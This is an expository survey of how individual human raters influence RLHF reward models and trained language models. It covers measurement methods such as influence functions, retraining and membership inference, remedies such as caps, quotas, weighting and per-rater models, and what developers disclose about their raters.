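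Comparing averages can miss part of a rater's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) describes an experiment with small models on a toy curve-fitting problem, in which removing one training example changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. Removing the only rater who covered a topic could have a similar effect. The models would no longer learn her preferences on that topic, and each run might settle on different ones.

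### Estimating the change without refitting

With 200 raters and 16 seeds, refitting takes 3,200 training runs, plus the runs on the full data. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effects of all the raters from one trained model. They work out how the model would respond if one judgement counted slightly less, then extrapolate to removing it completely. Write $\theta$ for the reward model's parameters, $M(\theta)$ for the outcome, $\ell_i$ for the training loss on judgement $i$ and $n$ for the number of judgements. Adding up the effects of all the judgements $D_j$ that rater $j$ made gives

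$$\Delta M_j \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in D_j} \nabla M(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how judgement $i$ changes the parameters. The matrix $H$, the curvature of the average loss, describes how strongly the rest of the data limits that change, and $\nabla M$ converts the change in the parameters into a change in the outcome.

The extrapolation is least reliable for raters who did a large share of the work. In the simple case of an average taste, it compares the rater with a pool that still includes them, so it estimates their effect as $w_j(1-w_j)$ times the gap between them and the other raters, when the true effect is $w_j$ times that gap. For a rater with a 5% share, the multiplier is 0.0475 instead of 0.05, which hardly matters. For a rater who did half the work, the estimate is half the true effect.

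Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same tendency in real data. They removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples in each of five datasets, then retrained. The estimates were usually too small but ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

They then applied the method to individual people. In MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, crowdworkers had written sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. The estimated effect of removing each writer's examples correlated with the actual effect at between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a person wrote did not predict their influence on accuracy. This is compatible with the shift formula, in which a large share of the work has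 no effect if the gap is zero. Some people improved the model on one genre and made it worse on another. Retraining without the 35,000 examples from the most prolific writer made the model worse overall. However, these people wrote examples instead of rating answers, and the model was simple, with only 50.4% accuracy on test examples with three possible labels.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to preference data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. They estimated how much each comparison hurt the model's predictions on a separate set in which raters had preferred a helpful, concise answer. A flipped comparison scored as more harmful than an untouched one 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.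 For comparisons flipped to favour flattery, the figure was 71%.

In the original data, with nothing flipped, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Some of the 47 are probably not rater errors, because the method searched for choices that conflict with a preference for concise answers, and someone who sincerely likes thorough answers would often make such choices. Which comparisons count as harmful depends on the examples used for checking. When Min and colleagues took these examples from HelpSteer2 instead, the 80% fell to 62%.

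Compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes made the calculation practical. For 100,000 comparisons, the preparation took 11.1 hours and the influence estimates another 92 seconds. Once the gradients are stored, adding up the estimates by rater takes almost no extra computation. Min and colleagues used simulated raters rather than real people, giving each different weights for qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

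Influence estimates are noisy too. Panda and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and found that one example's estimated influence was high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Their own method, which collects gradients throughout a single run with and without the suspect data in each batch, gave more consistent results. It also picked out examples planted to steer a model's opinions, so it is relevant to deliberate manipulation by a single user.

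Averaging over several trained models reduces this noise but not the extrapolation error. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work showing that influence functions in neural networks can measure something other than the result of retraining. The developer should check the estimates for a few raters by refitting the model without them, including some raters whose estimated influence is near zero.

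### Retraining the whole model

A reward model's scores don't fully determine how the language model will behave after training. To measure a rater's effect on that behavior, the developer has to repeat the preference training without the rater and compare the finished models' answers. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One repeat would add little to that total, but removing each of 40 raters in turn, with three seeds each, would take 7,200 petaflop/s-days, about twice as much as pretraining. A company would normally do this only for the few raters who stand out in the tests that need less computing.

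Each seed should rerun the whole process, including reward model training, because reusing one reward model hides part of the noise. The models being compared should also have moved equally far from their starting point. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of the two. The reward models agreed well for about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the one used in training giving higher scores. The data was not split by rater, so the same people could have contributed to both halves, but the result still suggests that comparing a lightly trained model with a heavily trained one could produce a gap unrelated to who was removed.

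Deleting a rater's judgements from the records doesn't remove all of that person's influence. In Anthropic's project, the answer a rater chose continued the conversation, and the company updated its models roughly weekly and had raters use the new versions. One rater's choices in week one could therefore affect the answers another rater saw in week three. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* treats such changes to later data as part of a judgement's influence, and retraining on the saved records can't measure them.

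### Predicting raters the model has never seen

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned its own raters' tastes. They divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, with three seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. In a separate test, newly hired raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did.

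The results are good evidence that the reward models had learned preferences most of these raters shared, and that InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on pleasing 40 particular people. However, the advantage was large, with the original raters preferring the biggest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. People who disagree about length can still agree that an answer should follow the instructions.

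The new raters came from the same vendors as the old ones, although they did not have to pass the screening test. If everyone those vendors supply shares a taste, it would help predict the new raters' choices as well as the old ones', so testing on the new raters cannot detect it.

Accuracy can also miss a rater's influence, because two reward models can predict new raters' choices about equally well and still produce noticeably different chatbots. Suppose removing one rater lowers the reward model's weight on length from 0.35 to 0.30. The predicted winner changes only when the answers' other qualities favour the shorter one by between 0.30 and 0.35. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1, this affects about 2% of pairs. Raters are almost evenly split on such pairs, so accuracy changes by less than 0.05 percentage points. Yet with $\tau = 0.1$, the same change in weight would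 lower a fully optimised model's log-odds of giving the longer answer by 0.5.

### Was this judgement used, and who made it?

Membership inference is an outsider's attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) tests this for preference data. The method divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model without preference training, then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. A large difference suggests that the pair was in the training data.

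For a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO on pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, the method gave a higher value to a pair used in training than to an unused one 93% of the time. For a version trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. DPO trains on the recorded answers directly, whereas in reinforcement learning they affect the model only through the reward model. On film reviews, where the preferred text was the more positive one, the method succeeded only 56% of the time even with DPO, because the model had learned the rule so quickly that pairs it had seen hardly stood out from new ones.

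*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a high success rate in guessing which answer a rater preferred does not necessarily mean that a model has revealed anything private, because the preference may be obvious from the answers. The paper therefore compares the trained model with one that has never seen the preferences.

None of these tests identifies the rater. The Stack Exchange preferences came from vote counts, so there was no individual rater to identify. To work out who made a judgement, someone would need other judgements by the same person, and that person's habits would have to be distinctive enough to recognise. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to imitate how particular raters explain their labels, and warns that such habits may reflect sensitive personal traits. A written explanation shows far more of a person's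 style than a choice between two answers.

An outsider who already had all of Marta's judgements could still test whether she was one of the raters. If the 52% were a real signal and her judgements were independent, combining 1,000 of them would raise that figure to about 94%. But 52% is so close to chance that there may be no signal to combine.

A rater can influence a model even when a membership test fails to detect her data. For example, reinforcement learning can pass on Marta's taste for long answers through the reward model without leaving a trace of any one choice. A test might also show that a DPO model was trained on her judgement about sourdough, even if her tastes were so ordinary that removing her data would change nothing else about the model.

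## Limiting rater effects in collection and training

A developer that finds its raters' tastes reflected in a trained model can hire more raters, train the ones it has, weight their judgements or change the reward model. Some of these remedies conflict. Training raters to judge alike reduces the differences between them, while hiring by quota brings in people who differ. To choose, the developer has to decide whether a rater's departure from the average is an error or a view that should count.

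### What the raters are for

Coyne describes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to answers the designers have no time to read, in which case a rater who disagrees with the designers is wrong. They may give evidence about facts, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive. Or they may hold authority and decide on the public's behalf, as a jury does. In Coyne's view, nobody gains that authority just by being hired to rate answers, but a randomly chosen, representative group can have it if the company agrees to accept the group's decisions.

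| Role | Whom to hire | How to check their work | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Compare with the designers' own labels | As noise; a majority vote usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Agreement between raters | As noise, in most cases |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither the designers' labels nor agreement | As part of the answer; keep the proportions |
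| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither the designers' labels nor agreement | By whatever rule is fair, which may be majority rule |

The raters' role depends on the question. Coyne would let designers settle a chatbot's tone, since it is their product, but would have a representative group decide whether the chatbot should take a side in a political controversy. A taste for long answers is mostly a matter of style. Marta's preference for them is an error if the designers have already decided how long answers should be, and a sentence in the instructions may correct it. But if the designers want to know what users like, her preference is evidence, and adding that sentence would spoil the data.

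Companies don't always keep the roles apart. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they hired raters using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers, which fits the first role. But in their instructions they asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose idea of harm applied. One rater could apply company policy and another a personal opinion, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. Companies can prevent this by wording the question to fit the role. They can ask "Which answer best fits our policy?" to get the designers' view, "Would most people find this offensive?" to learn about a community, and "Should the system be allowed to write this?" to get a decision.

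Coyne's main recommendation is to collect and process judgements of each quality separately and give each quality the role that suits it. This takes more computing than a single pipeline, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts in the final score.

### More raters, fewer comparisons each

Suppose raters' tastes for longer answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds, and the developer can collect 10,000 comparisons. Even if the developer measured each rater's taste perfectly, the average taste of $J$ raters would typically differ from the average in their population by $0.4/\sqrt{J}$. The last column also includes the randomness of single choices, using the earlier formula for the average taste.

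| Raters | Comparisons each | Error floor | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

If people were evenly split over length, a miss of 0.089 would make a fully optimised model with $\tau = 0.1$ give the longer of two otherwise equal answers 71% of the time, and a miss of 0.018 would make it do so 54% of the time.

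Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a similar result for reward models in general. They bound the difference between a reward model's error on its training comparisons and its error on new people. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters shrinks the bound only up to a point. For a given total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different person.

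That advice assumes that recruiting people costs nothing. If bringing in and training one rater costs as much as $c$ comparisons, the number of comparisons per rater that gives the most precise average is

$$m^* = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{v}{\sigma_u^2}}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of taste and $v$, about 4, is the variance that a single choice contributes. Here $v/\sigma_u^2$ is 25, so with $c = 100$ the best workload is 50 comparisons. A budget worth 10,000 comparisons then pays for about 67 raters and gives a standard error of 0.060, compared with 0.092 for 20 raters on the same budget.

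A developer also needs more than one comparison from each rater to estimate that person's taste, or to check their consistency by repeating items. Several of the remedies applied in training need a few dozen comparisons per rater.

### Caps on workload

Hiring 500 raters does little to limit individual influence if 20 of them do most of the comparisons. Capping each rater's share of the comparisons prevents this. With a cap of $c$, the effective number of raters is at least $1/c$, so a 1% cap guarantees at least 100.

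In the earlier example, 20 of 200 raters did 80% of the work, and the effective number of raters was 31. Capping each rater at 1% of the work, and dividing the excess equally among the other 180, would raise the effective number to 180. With 10,000 comparisons and a taste standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would fall from 0.075 to 0.036.

A developer can also equalise raters' influence after collecting the comparisons. Sana and colleagues divided the weight of each comparison in their panel by the number its rater had made, so that every member had equal total weight. In the example, this would lower the standard error to 0.049, which is still higher than with the cap. This is because the occasional raters made only about 11 comparisons each, and each of those, including its random error, would count 36 times as much as one from a busy rater.

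Caps take work away from experienced people, who may be good at it. When researchers retrained a model without the most prolific writer's examples (see the previous section), the model got worse overall. A cap on each person's share of the whole dataset still lets one person judge every question about medicines, so the developer also needs to cap shares within each topic and assign questions at random among qualified people. If only three pharmacists are available, each will judge a third of that topic on average, and the only real remedy is to find more.

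Limits on session length might help too, if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that strain makes raters' preferences drift together.

### Quotas

Many crowdworkers come from a narrow range of places. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that 22% of InstructGPT's raters were Filipino and another 22% Bangladeshi. Quotas correct the influence of a group's shared tastes by setting how many raters come from each group.

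Suppose the population consists of two equal groups whose average tastes for length differ by 0.23. Group membership then explains about 8% of the variance in taste. A pool drawn from only one group would miss the population's average by about 0.11, no matter how large it was, and a quota would remove that error. But with 20 raters, even a perfect quota lowers the error floor only from 0.089 to 0.086, because the other 92% of the variance lies within the groups.

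Applying quotas after collection means discarding a lot of data. The largest panel that Sana and colleagues could draw from PRISM while staying within a tenth of each target share had 145 people. Training on that panel alone cut the data from 57,750 pairs to 5,737. If the taste standard deviation were 0.4, going from 1,394 raters to 145 would raise the error floor from 0.011 to 0.033. The quotas also covered one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of older people and graduates but no older graduates.

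Recruiting to a quota from the start avoids this waste but is difficult. Survey organisations use small gifts, repeated reminders and appeals to public service to persuade randomly chosen people to take part, and still find it increasingly hard. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter doubt that these methods would work for rating, because many people have no interest in labelling data for AI. Some crowdworkers also give false answers about their background to protect their privacy, so a group of raters may be unbalanced even when it appears to meet the quota.

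### Instructions and training

When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement or report facts, the developer can try to make them judge more alike. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend several practices from survey design. Questions should need no more than an eighth-grade reading level. Definitions belong in the question itself, because respondents tend to skip instructions and rarely click on links. Survey designers spend weeks or months testing their wording and asking people how they understood it. Web surveys have also had some success with a prompt that asks people to slow down when they click through too fast; respondents slowed down and didn't quit early.

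Examples in guidelines need more care because raters rely too heavily on them, much as survey respondents tend to leave out less common cases when a question gives only common examples. A model trained on the raters' work can look better than it is, because its test data repeats the same patterns.

Survey organisations went furthest in limiting the effects of interviewers. In a standardised interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and answers a puzzled respondent only with neutral prompts, so that any interviewer would get the same reply. In 1997 the psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared this method with interviews in which the interviewer could explain what a question meant. Both methods were almost perfectly accurate when the question clearly fitted the respondent's situation. When the fit was unclear, explanations raised accuracy by almost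 60 percentage points, although the interviews took much longer. This is an argument for giving all raters the same explanation of a word such as "harmful", as well as the same question.

OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed hard cases with their raters in shared chat channels. Coyne objects that this diluted the independent judgement Anthropic seemed to want. The objection matters less for OpenAI, whose raters were supposed to follow the researchers.

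Training raters can also replace their individual tastes with a shared bias. Suppose 100 raters have an average taste for length that matches the public's, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average has a standard error of 0.04. Training reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, but the good examples in the guidelines are all long, which shifts every rater's taste by 0.2. The standard error falls to 0.01 and agreement improves, but the estimate is now off by 0.2. An ICC can't detect this bias. To check for it, the developer could have two people write separate versions of the training, assign raters to them at random, and compare the results. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter add that making raters more uniform is expensive and hard to scale.

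### Filters that remove a minority

Agreement with an answer key is a common test for careless raters, but it can also exclude careful raters whose tastes are unusual. Suppose a key has 100 pairs, and the choice depends on length in 30 of them. A careful rater who shares the designers' taste agrees with the key 80% of the time. An equally careful rater who prefers short answers agrees 80% of the time on the other 70 pairs but only 20% of the time on those 30, or 62% overall. A cut-off at 75% would almost always remove this person. That is appropriate if the raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, but if they are there to represent the public, the filter has excluded part of the group they should represent.

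Repeated items and questions with a provable answer are safer ways to check whether raters are careful, but a consistency filter like the one in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* can also favour strict raters.

Some developers keep every rater but give less weight to those who seem unreliable, a practice that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as a standard way to combine labels. The same problem returns in the mathematics. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses versions of the Bradley-Terry model with a trust term $\alpha_j$ for each rater:

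$$P_j(B \succ A) = \sigma\big(\alpha_j\,[r(B) - r(A)]\big)$$

All raters share the scores $r$. Unlike the multiplier $\beta_j$ in the first section, $\alpha_j$ can be negative, which lets the model correct for a rater who deliberately reverses their votes. But Joel sincerely prefers short answers. In a dataset where most raters like long answers and the answers differ mainly in length, the best fit for him is a negative $\alpha_j$, so his votes for short answers would raise the scores of long ones. If he agreed with the others about everything except length, his $\alpha_j$ would probably be positive but small, and all his votes would count for less, whatever the subject.

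### Weighting to match a population

If a group makes up a share $P_s$ of the population and $S_s$ of the raters, each of its members gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

The developer multiplies each judgement's training loss by this weight, or copies judgements to get the same effect. Eckman, Ma and colleagues found that copying judgements did not help with hate speech across the full set of tweets, so they repeated the test on tweets that 40% to 60% of people had flagged. Copying seemed to help on these difficult cases, perhaps because positive labels were less rare. However, they made only one version of each dataset, so part of any difference could come from which simulated judgements they happened to draw.

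Weighting becomes risky when a group has few raters. Suppose one of 500 raters is the only member of a group that makes up 5% of the population. That person gets a weight of 25 and the others about 0.95. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size falls from 500 to about 232. The model also learns the whole group's taste from one person, who might not be typical of it. If this rater's taste is 1.0 away from everyone else's, it moves the weighted average by 0.05, compared with 0.002 without weighting. Developers can limit the largest weights, an option that Sana and colleagues mention, but then the group remains under-represented.

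Weighting also requires population figures for the traits that affect judgements. Censuses provide these for age and education, but not for preferred answer length. Results from real preference data are modest so far. The weighted PRISM model that Sana and colleagues trained barely beat the unweighted one.

### Rater terms that average out

Weighting changes how much each person counts, but training still fits a single set of scores to everyone, which can differ from the average of people's own scores. Marta's gap in favour of the long answer is +2 and Joel's is −1, so their average is +0.5, but pooling their choices gave +0.30. The average and pooled gaps can even have opposite signs. If 30% of raters have a gap of +3 and 70% have a gap of −1, the average is +0.2, but raters choose the long answer only 47% of the time, so the pooled gap is −0.10.

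*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no method can reliably use anonymous comparisons to rank answers by average score. DPO ranks an answer by how often a random rater would prefer it to a random alternative, which can favour a compromise that few people want. In one example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. DPO ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average score.

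DPO's ranking also depends on which options the raters saw. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for 1,519 questions from Pew surveys and found that showing the options in different proportions could change the ranking for 306 of them.

With rater information, a developer can aim for the average directly:

1. Fit a separate reward model for each type of rater, or one model with terms for each rater.
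2. Score both answers in every pair with each type's model.
3. Average the scores, giving each type its share of the population.
4. Relabel each pair with the answer that has the higher average, and train on the new labels with DPO.

This approach requires a separate reward model for each type and a way to work out which type each rater belongs to. Shirali and colleagues also considered avoiding reward models by training with DPO only on pairs that every type judged the same way. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained model's ranking matched the average score on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO on one random label per pair. But the simulated raters judged each pair repeatedly until all three types agreed. Real raters wouldn't do that, so a developer would have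 to discard the disputed pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-like method that reliably finds the best model for the average score must discard disputed pairs.

Even if a developer knows only which pairs of judgements came from the same rater, it can estimate how much raters' tastes vary and partly correct DPO for that variation.

Rater terms also have smaller uses. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a mental-health dataset labelled by clinicians, adds terms for each clinician to the Bradley-Terry model to avoid overfitting the few judgements on each question. When raters give scores, Raj's rater corrections, described earlier and shrunk towards the average, may also make reinforcement learning more stable. In one test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, but the corrected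 reward did not.

The average score may not be the right target, though. A gap in log-odds measures how consistently someone chooses, not how much they care. If two people like long answers equally but one is distracted, the distracted person's gap will be smaller and count for less in the average. Pooling choices gives every judgement equal weight, however consistent the rater is. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average but acknowledge that the choice is social and political as well as technical.

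### Separate outputs for separate raters

Training a separate reward model for each rater would take far too much data. A design that needs less data shares most of the network across raters and gives each rater a small part of their own, either an output layer (a head) or a list of numbers that represents the rater (an embedding). *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the usual training, in which the model predicts each rater's judgements and the errors adjust both the shared part and that rater's own part.

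Barreto and colleagues use a simple version for preferences. A shared network turns each answer into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and rater $j$ has a weight for each:

$$r_j(x,y) = w_j \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Nobody has to name the features in advance. To adapt the model to a new person, the developer freezes the network and fits only that person's weights by ordinary logistic regression. Averaging everyone's scores gives the same result as scoring with their average weights, so a developer could reweight the raters to match another population without retraining the network.

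Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features such as length and the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new rater, a model with 32 learned features predicted the rater's other choices about 70% of the time. Fitting personal weights to features learned without rater identities did no better than a standard reward model, so training had to include the identities from the start. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large models of the time, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples.

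The simulated raters made no random errors, and their preferences were weighted sums, conditions that suit the method. A second test used existing reward models in place of people, after the researchers removed every example on which two or fewer of those models disagreed with the majority. The new design matched or beat the standard one in most cases. The theory also implies that when people mostly agree, a model that can tell raters apart may need more data to do equally well.

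Evidence from human raters is less encouraging. For classifying sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared ordinary models with models that had a separate head for each rater and models that learned from the proportion of votes. These alternatives had more effect on which comments the models and raters agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall. Asking language models to imitate a rater from a few labelled examples did not consistently help either.

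### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict each rater's judgments, a developer can choose whose judgments count. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as jury learning. In Coyne's account, the method models every rater in the dataset and lets the person using the system decide which people or groups should determine the result, and in what proportions. For example, a forum for teenagers might give them half the jury seats even if they supplied a tenth of the data.

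A jury's decision depends on both who sits on it and how their judgments are combined. If a jury of twelve has four people with Marta's taste and eight with Joel's, the short answer wins a majority vote eight to four. If the jury averages scores instead, the two answers tie, because four gaps of +2 cancel eight gaps of −1.

Coyne classes jury learning under authority, but predicted jurors don't decide anything. If only three teenagers rated anything, the predictions for the six teenage seats are based on just those three people. Filling the seats with invented people doesn't solve this because, as an earlier section showed, age, gender, race and education are weak predictors of how a new rater will judge. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 set-ups on three tasks and found that language models that had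 learned to reason by being rewarded for checkable answers were worse at predicting how people would disagree. A plausible reason is that such training rewards finding one right answer.

### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest change in training is to stop taking majority votes and use the proportions as a soft label. If two of three raters prefer answer B, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

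where $\Delta$ is B's lead in score. This loss is smallest at a lead of 0.69, which gives B a 67% chance. A unanimous vote has no such limit and pushes the lead as high as the rest of the data allows.

In the test by Ali and colleagues, keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than taking the majority vote did. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports that soft labels improved a model's ability to spot arguments that leave something unstated, a task on which people often disagree. The share of implicit cases the model found rose from 0.608 to 0.706. The soft-label model also had a different training objective, so the labels may not account for all of the gain.

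Developers can train on individual votes without first converting them into proportions, known as soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared the two methods on photographs that many people had labelled. Individual votes worked better when only a few votes per photograph were used, and the two methods did equally well when all the votes were used. Preference datasets rarely have more than a few judgements per pair, so keeping one row per judgement is a sensible default. It requires more storage and sometimes longer training, but no new method.

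The opposite approach is to keep only the pairs on which raters agree. *RA-DPO* (2026) tried this for sexism detection and compared the filtered data with random subsets of the same size. The results support an earlier finding, from other training data, that carefully selected subsets rarely beat random ones. A developer that filters by agreement therefore risks losing minority views for little or no gain.

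Keeping minority judgements in the data doesn't ensure that the model reflects them. When the majority and minority prefer different answers, a single set of scores can't rank both first. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked DPO's implied scores during training, separately for majority and minority preferences. The score advantage of the majority's preferred answers grew, while the minority's preferred answers started with lower scores than the alternatives and the gap widened.

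*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model whose answers reflect opinions in proportion to how common they are. The method needs only the comparisons, not demographic data, to infer which mixtures of opinion the population could contain. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and includes a setting that moves the model towards the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

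Giving each answer in proportion to its support can disappoint more users on average than always giving the most popular one. If 80% of users prefer one answer, a model that always gives it disappoints the other 20% every time. A model that gives it 80% of the time disappoints those who prefer it 20% of the time and everyone else 80% of the time, or 32% of users on average. Barreto and colleagues use a similar example, with a 51–49 split, to argue for reward models that adapt to each user. Such models would serve both groups on a matter of taste such as length. Shirali and colleagues point out that a single model may still be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

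## What developers should disclose about raters

Most of the calculations in the previous sections need facts that only the developer has. If a company reports that it collected 99,000 comparisons, an outsider can't tell whether they reflect the tastes of 2,000 people or of 20. The company could answer that with one page of figures, many of which it could take from its payment records and rating logs.

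### What an outsider needs to know

| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Number of raters and comparisons | How many people's tastes does the data contain? |
| Workload: the effective number of raters and the busiest rater's share, overall and by topic | Could a few people have set the model's tastes? |
| Assignment rule | Do raters differ, or did they judge different items? |
| Overlap and repeat rate | How much disagreement is passing error? |
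| Instructions, training materials and screenshots | Could the task itself have pushed everyone the same way? |
| Recruitment, screening and removals | Whose judgements are missing? |
| Pay and rules for rejecting work | Were raters free to give their own opinion? |
| Background and beliefs, with group sizes | Which groups are missing, and which comparisons have enough people? |
| Method of combining judgements | Did minority views reach training? |
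| Variance between raters for each main feature | How much might the average change with other raters? |
| Results of training controls | Do differences between raters show up in the finished model? |

Workload is the hardest entry to do without. When raters do unequal amounts of work, the design effect for an average preference is about

$$1 + \left(\frac{n}{J_{\text{eff}}} - 1\right)\rho$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $J_{\text{eff}}$ the effective number of raters and $\rho$ the ICC. Suppose the ICC for a taste for longer answers is 0.04. With an effective number of 219, the 99,000 comparisons are about as informative as 5,200 independent ones. With an effective number of 31, they are worth only about 770. If the developer doesn't publish the ICC, a reader can at least try plausible values. With 219 effective raters, ICCs between 0.01 and 0.05 give an effective sample size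 between 18,000 and 4,200. Nobody can guess the workload this way, because it depends on how one company organised one project.

Pay matters for the statistics as well as for fairness. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, and research in which workers given an ambiguous task tended to judge from the client's standpoint. If a company withholds pay for unusual preferences, its raters may agree closely because they are protecting their income. The ICC would then be low, and an outsider who didn't know the rejection rule could mistake the agreement for shared taste.

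Screening raters can have a similar effect. Díaz and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to favour the views of people who have experienced online harassment, and so excludes anyone who doesn't label several chosen tweets as toxic. The remaining raters will probably agree with one another more than the public would, and nobody could tell why from the final data alone.

### What existing standards cover

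Researchers have proposed several forms for documenting datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, includes a question about who collected the data and how much they earned. The data statements that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 have an entry for raters' age, gender, native language and relevant training.

CrowdWorkSheets is the most thorough on raters. Its 25 questions cover the exact instructions, how the developer selected and paid people, whether anyone analysed disagreement, and how individual responses relate to the final labels. They don't cover the number of raters, how the work was divided among them, or the rule for assigning items, so a developer could answer all 25 without giving readers what they need to calculate a design effect.

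Pollsters' disclosure rules come closer. In 2014 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) launched its Transparency Initiative, whose members disclose the wording and order of their questions, how they recruited respondents and how they weighted the results. AAPOR's disclosure standards also require pollsters to state whether their margins of error account for the design effect. Eckman and colleagues report that member firms' polls have been more accurate than other firms' polls, and suggest that willingness to disclose is a sign of good work. That doesn't mean disclosure would improve a careless developer's data.

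In *The Science of Data Collection*, Eckman, Kern and colleagues recommend publishing screenshots, training materials, item order and rater characteristics for rating work. In their 2026 course slides, Eckman and colleagues again ask for instructions, screenshots and selection methods, but put a question mark after demographics.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured what researchers report in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers at language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. On 72 tasks that people had checked by hand, the model's answers matched the agreed answers about as well as two people's answers matched each other.

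| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers report it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

The true rates are probably lower, because the search terms favoured papers that emphasise human ratings. Papers that used raters to evaluate a model reported less than papers that built a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend a minimum list of details to report, including the numbers of raters and items, raters per item, training, pay and access to the guidelines. Following this list would be a large improvement, but it omits workload, assignment and repeats.

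They also tested whether a checklist that the conferences introduced in 2022 had helped. Reporting was already improving before then, and it improved more slowly afterwards. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain, although the checklist may have made existing habits official. Part of the problem may be that authors can answer such forms with a yes or no. A similar checklist in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) has "Yes" and a pointer to the appendix beside a question about instructions, screenshots and pay. A form that required the figures themselves would be harder to complete as a formality.

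### What leading developers publish

Two papers from 2022 are still among the most informative about raters. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gave the approximate number of raters, their nationalities, the screening procedure and screenshots of the rating form. Anthropic's paper disclosed how much of its data came from a few people. Eckman and colleagues praise both as examples of transparency.

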